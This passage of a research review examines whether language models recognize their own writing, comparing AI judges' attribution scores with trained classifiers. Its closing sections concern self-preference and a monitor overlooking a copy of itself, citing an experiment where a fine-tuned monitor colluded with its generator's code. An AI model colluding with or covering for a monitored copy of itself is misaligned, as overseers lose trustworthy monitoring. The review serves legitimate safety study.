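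The comparison has several weaknesses. The analyses all follow one set of instructions and concern a few dozen statements, and the figure for Llama without examples is based on only about 200 texts. T5 received the political statement together with the analysis, while Claude and Llama received only the analysis. Dietrich describes Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B as unseen models, but T5 was trained on their texts under a fifth class, "unknown", so the score does not show how T5 would handle an unfamiliar model.

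Dietrich also trained T5 on labels that Claude had assigned with the help of its 40 examples, so T5 was not a fully independent basis for comparison. If Claude had made many mistakes, T5 would have learned to repeat them. Claude's labels were 99.6% correct, so this probably made little difference to the score.

Without examples, Claude recognized 79.1% of its own analyses, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Dietrich takes this as tentative evidence of self-recognition, but Claude identified Gemini's analyses better than its own, recognizing 96.9% of them. The recall and F1 scores imply that Claude also attributed roughly 9% of the other models' texts to itself, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 85% on its own texts. The same calculation gives about 95% on Gemini's.

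Desai and colleagues gave their judges no list of candidates, which made the task harder. The 34 models each wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 25 prompts of each kind, producing 2,542 English texts. The five judges each read one text at a time, without web access or other tools. They had to list their observations, weigh them and then name the laboratory, the model family and the exact model.

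| Judge | Right laboratory, three largest | Right laboratory, other eight | Right laboratory, all texts | Right family | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

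The three largest laboratories here are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A judge without a list has no fixed chance level, so a useful baseline is a judge that always gives the same answer. Always answering "Google" would be right for 14.7% of the texts, and always answering "OpenAI" for 11.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than either. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon did far better, and their near-perfect scores on the largest laboratories cannot come from always giving the same answer.

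The median text had 1,376 tokens, so these judges read longer texts than most of the classifiers in earlier experiments. Still, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the three largest laboratories stayed near 98% at every length. Argon's was 94.7% for texts of 500 to 999 words and about 99% for longer ones. The results do not show how the judges would do on a single paragraph.

For self-recognition, the most important figures are each judge's scores on its own laboratory's texts:

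| Judge | Anthropic's texts | OpenAI's texts | Google's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.7% | 100% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.2% | 82.7% | 32.1% |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did best on its own laboratory's texts, and it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never recognized a DeepSeek text. The other three judges did slightly worse on their own laboratory's texts than on those from the other two laboratories.

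Opus 5.5 and Argon wrote some of the texts they judged. Fable 5.2 wrote none, so its 99.3% measures recognition of other Claude models. Opus 5.5 attributed 83.8% of its own texts to Anthropic, while Fable 5.2 and Argon did so for 97.3% and 95.9% of the same texts. Opus 5.5 had written 12 of the 13 Anthropic texts that it attributed to the wrong laboratory. Argon attributed 86.7% of its own texts to Google, compared with 100% for Fable 5.2 and 98.7% for Opus 5.5. These two comparisons rest on only 74 or 75 texts each, but in both the author identified its own laboratory less often than two other judges did.

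Naming the laboratory is also a weak form of self-recognition. Opus 5.5 is a 2026 model, and it never correctly named the exact version of any 2026 model, so it never identified one of its own texts as written by Opus 5.5.

### Four causes of the gap

A model can score below a classifier on the same texts for four reasons. The texts may contain no usable signal, in which case the classifier's lead comes from luck or something other than style. The model may be unable to detect the signal. It may detect the style but not connect it with its own name. Or a response bias, such as always answering "no", may hide its ability to recognize its own text. Different tests can distinguish these causes.

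#### No signal in the text

To test for this cause, one can train the strongest available classifier on texts of the same kind and see whether it beats chance. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier beat chance on the cleaned code, which rules out this cause in that case.

Models may fail to identify exact versions partly because the texts carry too little signal. Modarres and colleagues' classifier often confused two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it easily separated two releases of Mistral Small. A lack of signal is therefore unlikely to explain why Fable 5.2 failed to identify the version for all but one of the texts by 2026 models. A classifier trained on those models' texts could show how much of the failure is due to the texts, but it would need more than the 75 texts per model that Desai and colleagues collected.

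#### A signal the model cannot read

Researchers can test whether a model can detect the signal by giving it labelled examples of each candidate's writing, so that it doesn't need to know in advance how any model writes. Dietrich's results suggest that Llama had trouble detecting the signal. With 40 examples, it was still right less than half the time on texts that Claude and T5 classified almost perfectly. The examples raised Llama's recall for Claude and Mistral but lowered it to 15.1% for GPT and 4.9% for Gemini, so Llama probably responded to the layout of some examples without learning all four styles.

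Another test avoids names by asking whether two texts have the same author. If a classifier passes this test and a model fails it, the model cannot detect the difference, at least in a way that affects its answers. The information may still be present inside the model. Barkhordar and Thapa cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found a self-recognition signal in models' internal activations and could bring it out by editing those activations.

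#### A style without the right name

A model may separate two styles perfectly and attach the wrong name to each. Its accuracy would then be far below chance, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Barkhordar and Thapa tested for this by asking a judge about both authors of a pair. The judge sees two solutions and must say which one model X wrote. In a separate question about the same solutions in the same order, it must say which one model Y wrote. If its answers are consistent, it names a different solution each time. Here is what four kinds of judge might do on 100 pairs, with invented figures:

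| Judge | Both answers right | Both answers wrong | Same solution named twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reads the styles and knows the names | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Reads the styles but swaps the names | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Always picks the longer solution | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A judge that swaps the names is only 6% accurate, counting half of the answers in the last column as right. But it answers consistently on 92 pairs, which a guessing judge would almost never do. In the real experiment, every judge scored below chance on two of the pairs of models, attaching the wrong names to styles it could tell apart.

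Giving a model labelled examples is a second test. If a few examples raise its score sharply, it could already tell the styles apart but didn't know which model each belonged to. This is the most likely explanation for Claude's rise from 70.4% to 99.6% in Dietrich's study, because 40 examples are too few to teach much about style from scratch. However, success with examples is not self-recognition, because the model is matching a text to labelled samples and could do so just as well if the labels were A, B, C and D.

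A model is especially likely to lack the name of its own version, because developers collect most of its training data before its release, so the data contain few or no texts attributed to it. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a candidate in one explanation because OpenAI had supposedly not released it yet. Most models in the study could identify a model's family from its identifier, with GLM the main exception, so they generally knew something about the candidates. When the judges in Desai and colleagues' study missed the exact version, they usually named an older model from the right laboratory, which also fits the explanation that models lack the names of recent versions.

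The link can also be weak instead of absent. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the Reddit users behind comments and varied how much it reasoned before answering. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, its accuracy rose 35.8 points for users it had rated a little familiar but hardly changed for very familiar ones. Researchers could run the same test on self-recognition. If more reasoning helps, the model has some knowledge of its own style that it does not use when answering quickly.

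#### Biased answering

A model's answering habits can make it seem better or worse at recognizing its own texts than it is. With yes-or-no questions, researchers can check for this by comparing how often the model answers "yes" to its own texts and to others'. If the two rates are the same, the model is not recognizing its own texts, whatever its accuracy.

If a third of the texts are a model's own and it can't tell which, answering "yes" to 90% of all texts gives it an accuracy of 36.7%, while answering "yes" to 10% gives it 63.3%. In Barkhordar and Thapa's test, raw accuracies ranged from 38% to 67%, so differences in how often the models said "yes" could account for nearly the whole range.

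Such habits may have nothing to do with recognition. In Bai and colleagues' study, DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. GPT-5's explanations show that it preferred to answer "no" when uncertain, because it thought it should not claim authorship without being sure. A model trained to be cautious could therefore fail this test even if it could recognize its own text fairly well. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would help, because researchers could then compute an AUC, which does not depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes".

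When a model has to choose which of two texts it wrote, it can't disclaim both, but it may favour the longer or better one. Researchers can check for this by applying simple rules, such as "choose the longer text", to the same pairs. A model that does no better than the best rule has not shown that it recognizes its own style. Researchers should also swap the order of the texts, since DeepSeek-V3 chose the first solution on 29% of its pairs with GPT-5, and Gemini did so on 75%. In Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, correcting for position changed accuracy by no more than 1.5 points.

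Several causes can affect a model's score at once. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 82.7% on OpenAI's texts partly because it answered "OpenAI" so often. Its 0.2% on the eight smaller laboratories shows that it either could not recognise their styles or did not treat those laboratories as possible answers. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could give it the list of 11 laboratories, or labelled examples from each, and see which change raised its score. Dietrich notes that his study did not compare results with and without a candidate list.

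### Is a trained classifier a fair yardstick?

One objection to the comparison is that the classifier has an unfair advantage. Sun and colleagues' classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled answers per model, solely to tell those models apart. Language models get no such training before they are asked whether they wrote a paragraph. Similarly, people can find their own recorded voices unfamiliar, and it would be odd to conclude much if a trained phonetician identified those voices better.

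A trained classifier measures how much evidence a text contains about which model wrote it, so it can help show whether a model failed to recognise its own text for lack of evidence. The classifier's training makes the comparison unfair only when researchers use the size of the gap between the classifier and the model to judge how capable the model is. For that, both need the same number of labelled examples.

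Dietrich's data allow a rough comparison, which favours Claude over T5. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached a macro-F1 of 0.996, while T5 reached 0.866 with about 220 training texts and 0.977 with about 440. T5's task was somewhat harder because it had to distinguish five classes instead of four, but Claude still needed far fewer examples, presumably because it already knew a great deal about writing. Llama did poorly with the same 40 examples, so not every large model has this advantage.

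A model given no examples has probably still had some training for the task, because the web contains a lot of machine-written text, some of it posted with the name of the model that wrote it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in a quality-filtered web collection from August 2026 were AI-generated. They argue that such exposure is a plausible reason why the judges recognize OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much better than smaller laboratories. A frontier model may well have been trained on more labelled ChatGPT text than any attribution classifier has. Researchers outside the laboratories cannot check this, because the training data are not public.

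A classifier can need little training. For the main collection of problems in Barkhordar and Thapa's study, the classifier learned from solutions to about 200 problems at a time, using only character counts. This simple program still beat all the models on cleaned code, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to an unequal amount of training.

A model's score without examples is also only a lower bound on its ability, just as a classifier's score is a lower bound on the signal. Rewording the question changed some of Barkhordar and Thapa's results by up to ten points. In a related task, Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol whether a person or a machine had come up with a text's ideas. Its accuracy was 85.0% with a bare question and 97.0% with a prompt that defined the terms and asked for structured reasoning. A weak result from one short prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model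 cannot recognize its own writing.

Language models have caught up with classifiers on the easier question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. On about 36,000 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1, a specialized commercial detector. These figures exclude human texts that a machine had edited, because Pangram defines that category differently. No one has yet compared the strongest models with classifiers at naming the author of the same texts, so it is harder to measure how much that gap has narrowed.

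### Does recognizing one's own style count as self-knowledge?

Suppose Opus 5.5 notices that a story ends quietly and returns to its opening, and concludes that a Claude model wrote it. A careful human reader could reach the same conclusion from the same clues, so it is debatable whether the model has recognized itself or only classified a text by a well-known author, in this case itself.

On one view, it doesn't matter how a model recognizes its own text. Bai and colleagues treat self-recognition as a behaviour, identifying one's own output, and consider it necessary for a model to be accountable for what it writes. The practical risks also depend on behaviour. A model that grades other models' work might favour its own, and a model that monitors a copy of itself might overlook the copy's misbehaviour. Both could happen whether the model recognized the text from outside clues or by some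 inner sense.

On the other view, self-knowledge requires some advantage over outsiders. A person knows what they had for breakfast in a way that an observer has to work out. If a model had similar access to its own authorship, it should recognize its texts better than equally capable models do. This suggests a simple measure:

own advantage = share of the model's texts that it attributes correctly − average share of the same texts that other judges attribute correctly

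When the laboratory counts as the answer, the author's advantage is 83.8 − 96.6 = −12.8 points for Opus 5.5's texts, with Fable 5.2 and Argon as the other judges. It is 86.7 − 99.3 = −12.6 points for Argon's texts, with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as the other judges. Novelty alone doesn't explain these disadvantages, because Opus 5.5 named Google for 98.7% of the texts by Argon, which came out three weeks after Opus 5.5.

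The measure separates knowledge of oneself from general skill because every judge reads the same texts. Barkhordar and Thapa used the same idea to test whether models prefer their own code, comparing how often model X chose its own solution with how often model Y chose X's solution from the same pairs. In a hypothetical case where X picks its own solution 70% of the time and Y picks X's 55% of the time, the 15-point difference is the combined preference of both judges for their own work, because any quality that both can see cancels out. Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own solutions by this measure, but the preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and similar surface features, apparently because it had preferred a way of presenting code rather than code it knew to be its own.

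Unlike outsiders, models have access to the probability they assign to each token as they read. A text should usually look less surprising to the model that wrote it, and Radvand and colleagues' test shows that such probabilities can identify an author almost without error. Barkhordar and Thapa mention evidence that these probabilities affect a model's preferences, since models tend to favour texts that surprise them less. A model that could use these probabilities when asked who wrote a text would have an advantage. The negative figures for Opus 5.5 and Argon suggest that these models don't do this, or that it doesn't help much when they read a text without its original prompt.

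Some evidence for privileged access comes from a different task. Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained on the same behaviour. This does not show that a model can, without being trained for it, recognize text it has already written.

On the current evidence, the strongest models recognize their own laboratory's writing the same way they recognize other laboratories' writing, as an informed outside reader would. If a monitor relies on visible habits to recognize a copy of itself, removing those habits should help prevent it from favouring the copy, as it did in ten of the twelve repeated tests on code. But training can undo that protection. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment by Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in which a monitor fine-tuned to recognize its generator's code still colluded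 effectively after the researchers removed the comments.
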